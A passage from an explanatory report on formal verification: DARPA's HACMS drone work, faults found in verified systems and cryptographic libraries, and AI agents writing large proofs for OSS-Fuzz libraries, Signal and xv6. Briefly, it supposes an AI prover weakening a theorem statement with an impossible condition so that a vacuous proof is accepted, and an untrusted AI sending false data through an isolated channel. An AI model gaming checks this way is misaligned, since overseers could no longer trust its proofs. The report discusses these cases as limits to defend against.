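However, only one team took part, and it had six weeks, while an army may keep a helicopter for decades. The rules excluded physical access, attacks on hardware and radio jamming, all of which a real enemy could try. Row-hammer, for instance, would break the assumption that the hardware is correct.

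The experiment also lacked a control. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the Air Team gave it authentication, a memory-safe language and separate partitions as well as proofs. Nobody attacked a version with the same redesign on a good unverified kernel, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The tests before phase 2 are weak evidence of the proofs' contribution, because authentication and memory safety alone would have stopped many attacks. The test that gave attackers full control of Linux is stronger evidence, because they were already past those defences and faced the kernel directly.

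A public contest added little evidence that the software was secure. DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention in August 2021 to attack the quadcopter, and none of them took it over. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* calls the software "unhackable", but it also reports that hackers could do as they liked with the camera and that DARPA had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly. The convention lasted only a few days. DARPA still maintains that nobody has hacked the system, but that is weaker evidence for a research vehicle than for a product that thousands of people have reason to attack.

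The test that gave attackers full control of Linux is the most relevant to provable AI safety. The Air Team proved nothing about the camera software but could still let hostile code run there, and engineers could in principle put an untrusted AI system in the same place. But the kernel blocks only forbidden channels, so a compromised camera could still send false data to the mission manager over the permitted one. The mission manager checked the data, but such checks cannot always establish what the camera saw. People use AI systems in order to act on their output, so much of the risk would pass through the channel that the kernel allows.

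The method also suits only some properties. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says that it works when the architecture alone can enforce the property, and is less useful if the architecture changes at runtime or the property depends on too many large trusted components.

### DARPA's successor programs

Over the following years, DARPA and its contractors tried to repeat the result on other systems. Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports a contract to apply the methods to US Navy programs, and DARPA lists satellites and self-driving convoy trucks among later uses. A program called Cyber Assured Systems Engineering automated more of the design. Its tools could alter an architecture to counter a threat, generate components from specifications and confine old code to virtual machines (Cofer, 2022, *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering*).

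Further programs dealt with problems that HACMS had left open. SafeDocs produced tools for building verified parsers, the routines that read incoming data. Another, Assured Micropatching, repairs old software whose source code is no longer available. *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) reports that the Army used formal methods in a 2024 test under Assured Micropatching to protect a light vehicle, the Polaris MRZR. Even after the red team broke in, it could not make the vehicle do anything that its operator had not approved. As in HACMS, the guarantee limits what an intruder can do without keeping every intruder out.

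The current PROVERS program aims to let ordinary engineers use formal methods without intensive training. One of its teams has completed a first integration of seL4 with commercial mission software for drones, according to slides from Collins Aerospace (2025), the successor to Rockwell Collins.

It is hard to say how far these methods have spread. In *Provable Security*, a set of slides for the Pentagon's research office, Shull (2026) counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's formal methods work to military acquisition programs. Mills and colleagues, writing for the Army, call the successes of the past decade "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". Both can be true, since a transfer may involve only one tool or component. DARPA is running larger pilot projects from 2025 to 2028, and the Army is considering one that would cover a whole line of acquisitions.

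Mills and colleagues also repeat DARPA's estimate that broad use of formal methods could remove 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities, but they do not explain how DARPA arrived at it. The HACMS vehicles' communications problems are a reason to doubt that the benefit would be so large unless people also specified and verified the protocols.

### Why adoption took so long

In the 2019 defence authorisation act, Congress told the Pentagon to study HACMS tools. In its report on the 2026 act, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a strategy to move DARPA's research into regular use. In May 2026 Shull was still asking industry for comments on a draft. DARPA had been demonstrating the technology for more than a decade by then, so technical feasibility cannot have been the only obstacle to adoption.

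Fisher and colleagues predicted much of the difficulty in 2017. They cited a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. They also expected the extra time verification takes to deter companies that compete to release products first, and noted that software makers generally did not pay for the damage their bugs caused. A company pays the full cost of its proofs, but much of the benefit goes to its customers.

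Shull lists the belief that formal methods are prohibitively expensive among the "misconceptions" that hold them back. He cites a 2025 Pentagon assessment that found benefits for cost, quality and schedule, but his slides give no figures. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* also claims that engineers can build systems of this type for less than the cost of traditional testing. That may be right for systems that need only isolation, but it does not show that proving the functional correctness of a whole aircraft's software would be affordable.

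As part of PROVERS, Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried formal methods tools with ordinary programmers at the defence company BAE Systems who maintain a large body of C++ code. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* reports that the programmers did not want to learn a new language for specifications or annotations, so the researchers excluded proof assistants from the start.

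The team did try some tools that use annotations. One required seven lines of annotation for a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9, just to prove that the total is greater than 0. The tool could not prove without help that the loop would end, which is obvious even to a novice, and this made the team trust it less.

Automatic analysers needed less work but produced more than 160,000 warnings, 40,000 of them about library code that the programmers had not written. Many warnings flagged only possible faults, so someone would have to check them by hand. Results also varied between tools. On a small file with several known bugs, two tools gave no warnings, while others gave one, three and 17, and the tool that gave 17 still missed a memory leak.

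Better tools could fix much of that, but the project also had no written requirements for individual functions. Until someone worked out what each function was supposed to do, even a perfect prover could check only general properties, such as the absence of memory errors. Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing code partly for this reason, and most military software is existing code. HACMS avoided the problem by rewriting the critical parts and isolating the rest, but that requires engineers to find clean boundaries in the old system.

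Shull's office proposes five levels of requirements, so that programs can start with less than full verification. At the lowest level, a contractor supplies a description of the system's architecture, which a tool extracts from the code. Higher levels add descriptions of all valid inputs, then certificates of memory safety, then proofs of chosen properties. Only the top level requires functional correctness specifications and proofs of security against defined threats. The office has not yet decided how a contract should state these requirements, and in the slides Shull asks industry how the government would know whether the work had succeeded.

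## Failures found in verified systems

The HACMS red team found no memory corruption or breach of isolation in the verified components it assessed, but it found faults in specifications and communications. People who have looked for faults in other verified systems similarly report finding them in the specification, the model of the environment, the unverified code around the proved part, or the tools, and hardly ever in the proved code.

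### Three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to keep their data consistent even when some of them crash or the network loses messages. Programmers often make mistakes in the protocols for this, such as Paxos and Raft. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs:

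| System | Lines of code | Verified protocol code | Shim layer | Specification | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The shim is the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the network, the disk and the operating system. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a program duplicated or reordered network packets and cut disk writes short. They also checked whether each known bug from one system, verified or not, occurred in the others. They looked specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none.

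Nine of the 11 shim bugs could make servers crash or hang, and others made them give wrong answers. Chapar is supposed to guarantee that no client sees an effect without its cause. Suppose client A sets a value to "NA" and then to "Request", and client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply". If the network delivers A's first update again, a server overwrites "Request" with "NA", and a third client sees the reply without the request. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as their formal model requires, but they had built the program on UDP, a network protocol that can lose or duplicate packets.

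One Verdi bug is hard to classify. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the leading server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function that used up the stack came from proved code and would have computed the right list, but the proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer fault in the run-time system, although an operator might reasonably call it a failure of verified code.

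The specification faults had not yet caused wrong behaviour, but they would have allowed it to pass verification. IronFleet's server contained code to stop it from executing a duplicated request twice. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers said they knew the specification allowed this and that their definition of consistency did not rule it out. They then added a comment to warn users.

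The worst tool fault was in IronFleet's build program. If the automatic prover crashed, the build program could report any program as verified, even one that asserted a falsehood, because it read the prover's first message and ignored the second, which reported the crash. The prover included in the IronFleet package did crash, because its libraries were incompatible. The fault was not in the part of the tools that reasons about proofs.

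Fonseca and colleagues cite redundancy to explain why they found no bugs in the protocol code. A verified component can violate a proved property only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier hides a matching mistake in the code. In the shim layer, a single mistake can cause a failure. That layer and the other interface parts typically total a few hundred lines, so testing them is practical. The researchers' test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

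### A proved handshake and a reused key

Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven discovered the 2017 KRACK attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. The attack did not depend on a programming mistake. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post from the day the news broke, discusses how the attack went unnoticed even though the connection procedure had a formal security proof.

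When a device joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the access point. This handshake confirms that both sides know a shared secret and gives them a fresh key. The device then encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number, which must never repeat under the same key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved in 2005 that the negotiated key stays secret. Vanhoef also told a conference in 2017 that the encryption method had a security proof.

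The attacker sits between the device and the access point and proceeds as follows.

1. The access point sends message 3. The device installs the key, starts its packet numbers from the beginning and replies with message 4.
2. The attacker blocks message 4, while the device starts sending encrypted data.
3. The access point has had no reply, so it sends message 3 again, as the standard requires.
4. The device installs the same key again, which resets the packet numbers. Its next packets reuse numbers that it has already used.

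The key and packet number together determine a string of bits called the keystream. The device encrypts data by flipping each bit where the keystream has a 1. If the keystream is 1011, a packet containing 0110 becomes 1101. After the reset, the device reuses the same keystream, so a packet containing 0011 becomes 1000. An attacker who can guess the first packet, perhaps because it is a routine request, can compare 0110 with 1101 to recover 1011. Applying that to 1000 gives 0011, the secret content of the second packet.

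The attacker never learns the key, so the attack does not contradict the 2005 theorem. It also does not contradict the proof about encryption, since such proofs assume that packet numbers do not repeat. Neither proof covered when a device installs the key, although the protection of real traffic depended on it. Researchers later built a formal model that includes repeated packet numbers, found the attack in it, and proved that certain countermeasures proposed by Vanhoef and Piessens prevent the attack.

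### Secrets that leak through timing

seL4's confidentiality proof covers leaks through memory and the registers that the kernel knows about. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) acknowledges that the verification "has no concept of time", so it supports no claim about how long anything takes.

Timing can reveal a secret because programs share the processor's caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data. A spy program fills a cache with its own data, waits while another program runs, then reads its data back and times each read. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used. If those parts depended on a secret, the spy learns something about it.

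Researchers traditionally worried less about programs that send signals in this way on purpose, because an attacker would need a malicious program on the inside. The Spectre attack, which became public in January 2018, showed that an attacker can get innocent code to send them. Murray and van Oorschot use a fragment like this one:

```
if (i < ARRAY_LEN)
    r = a[i];
```

A modern processor often guesses the result of a bounds check and reads a[i] before it knows whether i is in range. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the value it read, so the program still computes the right answer, but the cache stays changed. If the code had already used that value to choose another address to read, the part of the cache that was filled reveals the value, which may be a secret from beyond the end of the array. A proof based on the documented meaning of the instructions would miss this leak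 because the documentation deliberately leaves out caches and guessing.

In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) proposed that operating systems should isolate programs in time as they already do in memory, and built a version of seL4 that does so. When it switches between programs that must not communicate, it clears the caches and other stored state inside the processor core. It divides the larger caches among the programs and gives each program its own copy of the kernel. Clearing a cache takes longer if the last program changed a lot of data, and this delay can reveal information about that program, so the kernel always waits for the worst-case time. The overhead was low, but the Arm and x86 processors of the time held some state that no instruction could fully clear.

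Hardware researchers have since added an instruction that clears all of it to an open-source RISC-V processor, using 0.4% more silicon. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) uses this instruction to attempt a proof that seL4's developers had considered infeasible in 2011. Manufacturers do not specify the exact order in which a chip accesses memory, so nobody can model it. The team instead lists every address that a program might touch, shows that they all lie in that program's share of the hardware, and reasons about every possible order. The result applies only if the hardware meets a stated contract, the system runs on one processor core, and the policy forbids all communication between the programs. In 2023 the team was still repairing seL4's existing proofs to fit the changed kernel.

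Others are trying to prove that hardware meets such contracts. *Granite* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs that a RISC-V processor design meets a contract of about 700 lines, which specifies what its instructions do and what their timing may reveal. With these proofs, the processor design no longer has to be trusted, but the contract and a model of the memory system still do.

seL4 also had a leak that did not involve time. In 2012 the team finished its confidentiality proof and warned that the theorem could miss a leak through any processor state that the kernel never reads. Within a month, Murray and van Oorschot report, Anna Lyons found one. The kernel failed to clear a flag that Arm chips use to coordinate memory updates, and two programs could have used it to signal to each other. The team then proved properties of a fuller model of the Arm instruction set, to check that no other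 state of this kind remained.

### Defects in verified cryptography

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes the nine-year record of HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. The developers generate 135,000 lines of code from 245,000 lines in F\*, a language for writing programs together with proofs, and the compiler adds 1,800 lines of unverified C. Twice, the developers found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the unverified C, which makes up little more than 1% of the code.

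The record of libcrux, a younger library from Karthikeyan Bhargavan's company Cryspen, is more contested. *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (GitLab, December 2025) described a fault in unverified code for Arm chips that lack a certain instruction. The code computed wrong hashes, which led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures. Bhargavan wrote that he had introduced the bug and had tested the code only on newer chips, which never ran the faulty part. He added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

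*We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), from Nadim Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, reports errors in CE Labs' specification of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step expands a d-bit number x by multiplying it by 3,329, dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. The rounding requires adding half the divisor before dividing, but the specification always added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down and correct only for the reverse step. With d = 1, it turned 0 into 832 instead of 0, and 1 into 2,496 instead of 1,665. A second error left a step out of the encryption specification. The running code was correct in both cases.

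A proof that the code matched these specifications should therefore have failed, but the developers had told F\* to accept the relevant module without checking it. The third error was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, are never larger than 1. It went undetected because the default settings skipped slow proofs, although the documentation listed that module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification again before the developers accept it, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated check that ever turned the slow proofs on.

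The exchange was bitter, but anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. These errors are evidence that users can't rely on a project's own description of what it has verified. They don't show that a checked proof was false, since nobody had run the checks.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One, a mismatch in byte order between versions of the code, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another was a counter that could wrap round to zero and reuse numbers that should never repeat, the same kind of failure as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but reports that the two projects differ in how well they document the limits of their proofs and whether they run the proofs routinely.

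Cryspen had fixed two of the faults, both in digital signature code, by early March, according to Symbolic Software (2026). In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen now promises a public advisory for every release from February 2026 onward that fixes a bug. More advisories followed, including RustSec's *Incorrect Output of Incremental Portable SHAKE API* (2026), about a function that dropped the first block of its output when a program asked for more than one block. Because the policy changed, the rise in advisories is poor evidence that the library got worse.

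### Faults in the tools and ways to find bad specifications

To verify libcrux, Cryspen uses a tool called hax, which translates Rust code into F\*. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) describes small programs written to expose gaps in the translation. In one, the code sets a bit that it should clear, and an "assume" instruction then makes F\* treat the bit as clear. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so F\* accepts every later claim in the function. Another gap is that a sum that grows too large stops the program in the F\* version, but Rust programs compiled for release usually continue with a wrong result. Symbolic Software wrote these examples, so they are not faults in a product, and it confirmed that hax properly verifies simple loops and arithmetic.

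Proof assistants can also mislead their users. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean marking an implausibly short proof of the theorem as checked. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a text, and Ilunga stresses that it did not affect the soundness of Lean's core. Lean's developers have fixed it. The failure in IronFleet's build program was also outside the core. Anyone who relies on the displayed result is therefore trusting more than the few hundred or few thousand lines of a proof checker. Fonseca and colleagues note that correct tools matter even more when the programmer is an adversary, which is a concern if untrusted AI models write the proofs.

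A prover can help find bad specifications. *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build verified software, had agents try to prove that the specifications were false for the reference code, impossible to satisfy, or in conflict with each other. This exposed 38 defects in 9 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and Codex found 30. The method would not catch IronFleet's fault, because the code still satisfies a specification that demands too little. To find faults of that kind, Fonseca and colleagues wrote a program that disables parts of the code at random and checks whether the rest still passes verification. It rediscovered the IronFleet gap, though for one function it needed about 8,000 attempts on average.

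### What a proof gives its users

Murray and van Oorschot argue that experts understand "proof" as a guarantee that depends on assumptions, while other people tend to hear a promise that no attack will work. Even specialists find the assumptions difficult. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

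They also value the work of proving because it makes people examine every part of a system, so even an unfinished proof may improve it. But developers sometimes change a system only to make a proof possible. Researchers who analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, added a message to the protocol so that they could prove it secure. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the message stopped a real attack or only helped the proof. Such a change can even do harm. The confidentiality proof for seL4 required a scheduler with fixed turns, which may have opened new timing leaks.

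Defenders of verification reply that proofs make faults rarer and confine them to a known list of assumptions. Klein wrote in 2009 that the seL4 proof takes "7,500 lines of C code out of the equation". The cases above mostly support him on where the faults lie. The support for a known list is more mixed:

| Fault | Location | Did the developers state the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapar applies an update twice | Unverified code | Yes, in the formal model of the network |
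| Verdi runs out of stack memory | Run-time system | No |
| IronFleet may execute a request twice | Specification | They knew of it but documented it later |
| Wi-Fi devices reinstall a key | Model of the protocol | Partly (packet numbers must not repeat) |
| seL4 leaks through an Arm flag | Hardware model | Yes, as a general possibility |
| seL4 leaks through timing | Hardware model | Yes |
| libcrux's ML-KEM specification is wrong | Specification | No, they listed the module as verified |

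A stated assumption helps only if someone checks it against the real system, and Murray and van Oorschot observe that few people outside certification laboratories have a reason to do this. They also know of no way to measure how much a proof is worth when one of its many assumptions fails.

There is only limited evidence that verified software fails less often than other software. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified distributed systems they studied, but found 12 in a sample of a year's bug reports from four unverified ones. They warn against comparing the totals because the unverified systems were up to 374,000 lines long and had many more features and users, and because the researchers counted only reported bugs in those systems instead of searching for new ones.

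Those 12 were only about 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample. About 70% were in storage and management tools, so a perfect proof of the protocol would have left most of the reported bugs in place. The Csmith experiment is a better comparison, because it ran the same kind of random tests on CompCert and ten other compilers and found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved optimiser. For cryptography, Bhargavan says that verification tools can rule out or limit most of the kinds of bugs found in libraries such as OpenSSL, but he gives no bug count for an unverified library to compare with HACL\*'s nine-year record.

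## Proofs written by AI: open-source libraries and Signal

Human specialists wrote nearly all the proofs for seL4, the original CompCert and the HACMS vehicles. Their time is expensive, which is one reason so little software comes with a proof. In 2026 AI agents took over much of this work. One project produced about 180 million lines of proof, whereas the seL4 proofs did not pass one million until 2022. Cheaper labour makes it easier to see which of the older difficulties came from its cost.

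### Why nobody has to trust the author

Language models often produce plausible but wrong text, and when that text is a program, someone has to find the mistakes. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued that proofs are different, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He forecast that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, both by making proofs much cheaper and by creating a need for assurance about all the code it writes. He said he would choose AI-written code with a proof over handwritten code.

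An agent writes a proof in a loop. It proposes a step, the proof assistant returns an error or a list of what remains to be proved, and the agent tries again. Take the part of Hoare's division proof about a single pass of the loop. An agent might first state it in Lean like this:

```
theorem pass (r y q : ℕ) :
    (r - y) + y * (1 + q) = r + y * q
```

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 is 0. With r = 2, y = 5 and q = 0, the left side is 0 + 5 × 1 = 5 and the right side is 2. The statement is false, so the checker will reject every attempt to prove it. The agent will get stuck on the case where y is larger than r. It may then add the missing condition y ≤ r, which holds whenever the loop body runs and makes the proof easy.

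But an agent allowed to edit the statement could add the condition r < r instead. No number satisfies that condition, so the theorem would apply to nothing, and Lean would still accept the proof. Lean checks only the steps of a proof, so people have to check the statement themselves. Many statements in the Lean port of CompCert had similar flaws.

Slides from Lean (2026) describe how Ilya Sergey, of the National University of Singapore, verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains, with help from Claude. A borrow checker rejects programs that might use a reference to data that is no longer valid. The 39,000 lines of work took 27 working days, four or five times as fast as the five to six months estimated without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. Later in the year, agents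 worked with much less help.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds verification tools, chose specifications that already existed. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, a programmer writes a short entry point that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to the library. For an imaginary file parser, it might look like this:

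```
test_one_input(data, size):
    doc = parse(data, size)
    release(doc)
```

Whoever writes an entry point expects that no input will make the library crash. A fuzzer checks this for a sample of inputs. The project turned the same expectation into a theorem:

```
for every data with size < 64 MB,
running the compiled test on data ends in a normal exit
```

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means that no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion occurred. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has about 160 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could test them all.

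Suppose the parser copies a record into a 16-byte buffer and checks the record's length everywhere except on one path, which it takes only if four bytes match a checksum. A fuzzer that chose those bytes at random would reach the path once in about 4.3 billion tries, which at a thousand tries per second takes around 50 days on average. Real fuzzers use better methods than random choice, but they can still miss such paths for years. An agent proving the theorem has to show that the record fits at every copy. It can't do this on the faulty path, so the proof fails there and shows where the bug is.

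Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 239 entry points in the compiled code of 123 libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with roughly 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. It adds that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, and prepared fixes for them.

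If 18,000 instructions is typical, the 239 binaries contain about 4 million instructions, though entry points in the same library share much of their code. That is on the scale of Hoare's million-line target, at the lowest level of verification he recognised. The kind of code is more surprising than the amount, because people wrote all these libraries without verification in mind, and the grand challenge had done worst with such code.

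The theorems have several limits:

- They cover only the code that an entry point calls, and on average the project had about two entry points per library.
- They apply to programs that run as a single thread.
- They concern binaries for RISC-V processors, within a model of the processor and of Linux. Most PCs and servers have x86 chips and most phones have Arm chips. A compiler produces different instructions for each, so the theorems do not carry over, although fixes to the source code do.

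Others have begun to work on x86. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what the security company Zellic believes is the first published proof about the whole execution of a 64-bit x86 Linux program, including its standard C library. Leip concedes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. He prefers to verify binaries because this removes the need to trust the compiler and lets one framework cover programs written in any language.

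The weakest part of the Anthropic project is its theorem, which only rules out crashes. A parser that returned an empty document for every file would satisfy it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break unwritten rules for how software should behave, and notes that these rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A no-crash theorem misses most of them for the same reason, but it can catch some if the entry point contains assertions. For example, if the entry point compresses data, decompresses it and asserts that the result equals the original, the theorem is much stronger than if it only calls the two functions.

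zlib, a compression library in very wide use, has proofs of stronger properties. Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib in Lean and proved that decompression always recovers the original, for any data under 1 GB and at every compression level. That is close to what users want, but a pair of programs that merely copied their input would satisfy it too. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format. This excludes plain copying, because compressed data must have the right structure. Yet the standard lets a compressor store data uncompressed inside that structure, so even this theorem does not promise smaller files.

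### Signal's protocol in machine code

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents from Google DeepMind that proved harder properties, namely security properties of libsignal's compiled code for 64-bit Arm processors. Libsignal is the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app and several others.

One agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and people approve it. A formal model of the Arm instruction set defines what each instruction does. A team of agents then writes proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's core has checked it against the approved specification. This stops an agent from swapping the theorem for an easier one, as in the r < r example.

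The theorems cover the PQXDH handshake, which sets up a conversation, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys afterwards. A simplified ratchet is enough to explain two of the properties. Suppose two phones share a key k₀ and a one-way function H, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse.

1. After the first message, both phones compute k₁ = H(k₀) and erase k₀. After the second, they compute k₂ = H(k₁) and erase k₁.
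2. A thief who now copies k₂ from one phone cannot work backwards to k₁ or k₀, so the earlier messages stay secret. This is forward secrecy.
3. The thief can still compute H(k₂) and go on reading. But if the phones agree on a fresh secret s and compute k₃ = H(k₂, s), a thief who does not know s can no longer follow. This is post-compromise security.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also proved authentication, meaning that each party is really talking to the other, and the secrecy of the handshake. They used two kinds of proof. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect and can be undone only with the right key, and shows that an attacker cannot obtain the key by combining messages. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and the attacker as any efficient program, and shows that breaking the protocol would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

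Researchers had long ago proved security properties for protocols on paper, including the Wi-Fi handshake that the KRACK attack bypassed. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. De Moura reports that Signal Shot, a separate public project, plans to translate Signal's Rust code into Lean and prove the translated code correct. Rust is closer than machine code to what programmers write, but proofs made this way depend on the translator, a risk that working from machine code avoids. Symbolic Software found several gaps in hax, a similar tool.

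The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a figure of over three million, presumably because that count includes less of the development. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German news report, says the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the material.

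The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that nobody has proved. That is a small fraction of the whole, but three times the length of the seL4 kernel. A mistake there could make the theorems worthless without any agent or checker detecting it. DeepMind tested for this by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. According to Schock, the system proved the altered version insecure in both cases. The specification was therefore strict enough to exclude both bugs, which is reassuring, but two is a small sample.

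The binary was also much smaller than the Signal app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that it was a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, and did not include all of libsignal. The theorems therefore do not cover group chats, the app's screens or the phone's operating system. Even if the proofs about the ratchet hold, someone who takes over the phone can read messages after the app has decrypted them.

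### An operating-system kernel with eight cores

A project at MIT allows a more direct comparison with seL4. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that MIT uses for teaching. Xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, about three quarters as many as seL4. It also does several things that seL4's designers avoided to make their proof possible: it runs on several processor cores at once, leaves interrupts on inside the kernel, and includes a file system that must survive power cuts.

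Their most striking theorem covers the entire system: if a user types `echo hello world`, the machine can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. To satisfy this, the kernel has to start up correctly, load the right program, keep other programs out of its memory and handle every interrupt, regardless of the order in which eight cores run. The theorem also covers a handful of other commands, as well as files that persist after a reboot.

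When a machine has several cores, even a simple read is complicated. In the model, memory is a numbered log of writes, and each core has a timestamp that marks how much of the log it must take into account. Suppose write 1 sets a flag to 0 and write 2 sets it to 1. A core with timestamp 1 may still read 0, because the second write may not have reached it. Once it has read 1, it can't read 0 again unless a later write sets the flag back to 0. Certain instructions force a core to take the whole log into account, and the kernel has to use them in the right places.

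A proof that dealt with every core and memory cell at once would be unmanageable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich divided their proof more cleanly than seL4's by using concurrent separation logic, in which each piece of the proof may refer only to the parts of the machine that it owns. A function owns the data behind a lock only while it holds the lock. Two functions can never own the same data at once, so the agents could verify functions one by one.

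The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. It also exposed one in the official RISC-V model on which the theorem depends, and another in a tool that translates that model into Lean. The model is part of the trusted base, so a finished proof would not normally reveal a bug in it. The researchers found this one because they were working through the details of each instruction.

Their theorem leaves out some properties that seL4 has. It limits what the machine may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so a machine that printed nothing would satisfy it. The researchers answer that one can run xv6 and see that it responds. They did not prove that programs keep making progress, or that one program cannot learn another's secrets. If the user overwrites the shell with `echo xx > /sh`, the theorem allows any output, although the kernel still protects itself.

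### What a line of proof costs now

The proof-to-code ratio has risen sharply since seL4:

| Project | Code | Lines of proof | Per line of code | Per machine instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | 23 | – |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines, 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | 240 | 183 |
| One OSS-Fuzz binary | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | – | 33 |

By this measure, the xv6 proof was ten times as long as seL4's. This is partly because it follows the hardware through each stage of each instruction, while seL4's 2009 proof stopped at the C code. Agents also have little reason to keep proofs short, since nobody has to read them. The OSS-Fuzz proofs are shorter per instruction than the xv6 proof, as expected, since they prove a weaker property of single-threaded programs.

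By a rough comparison, the xv6 proof took nearly 30 times less human effort per line of code than the seL4 proof. The xv6 proof took 102 days, including building its framework from scratch. If both researchers worked on it every day, that is about 0.56 person-years, or 0.08 per thousand lines of code. The tools, specifications and functional correctness proofs for seL4 took about 20 person-years, or 2.3 per thousand lines. The comparison leaves out the price of running the AI agents, and the two kernels have different guarantees. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports that supervising AI provers costs 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, a similar range, but also that critical defects escaped.

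On seL4, longer proofs took people more time because people wrote every line. On an AI-assisted project, people spend their time on the plan and the specification instead. Kaashoek and Zeldovich described their approach in detail and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The amount that people must write or check, which for Signal is the 26,000 trusted lines, is now a better measure of human effort than the number of lines in the proof.

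Longer proofs still take more machine time, and they may be harder to maintain. A theorem about a compiled binary applies only to those exact bytes. If a programmer changes one line or uses a newer compiler, many instructions may change, and agents will have to repair the proof. Repairs were manageable for seL4, where the proofs concerned source code. For binaries that change every few weeks, the effort will depend on how much of each proof the agents can reuse, and the projects are too recent to have a record of such repairs.

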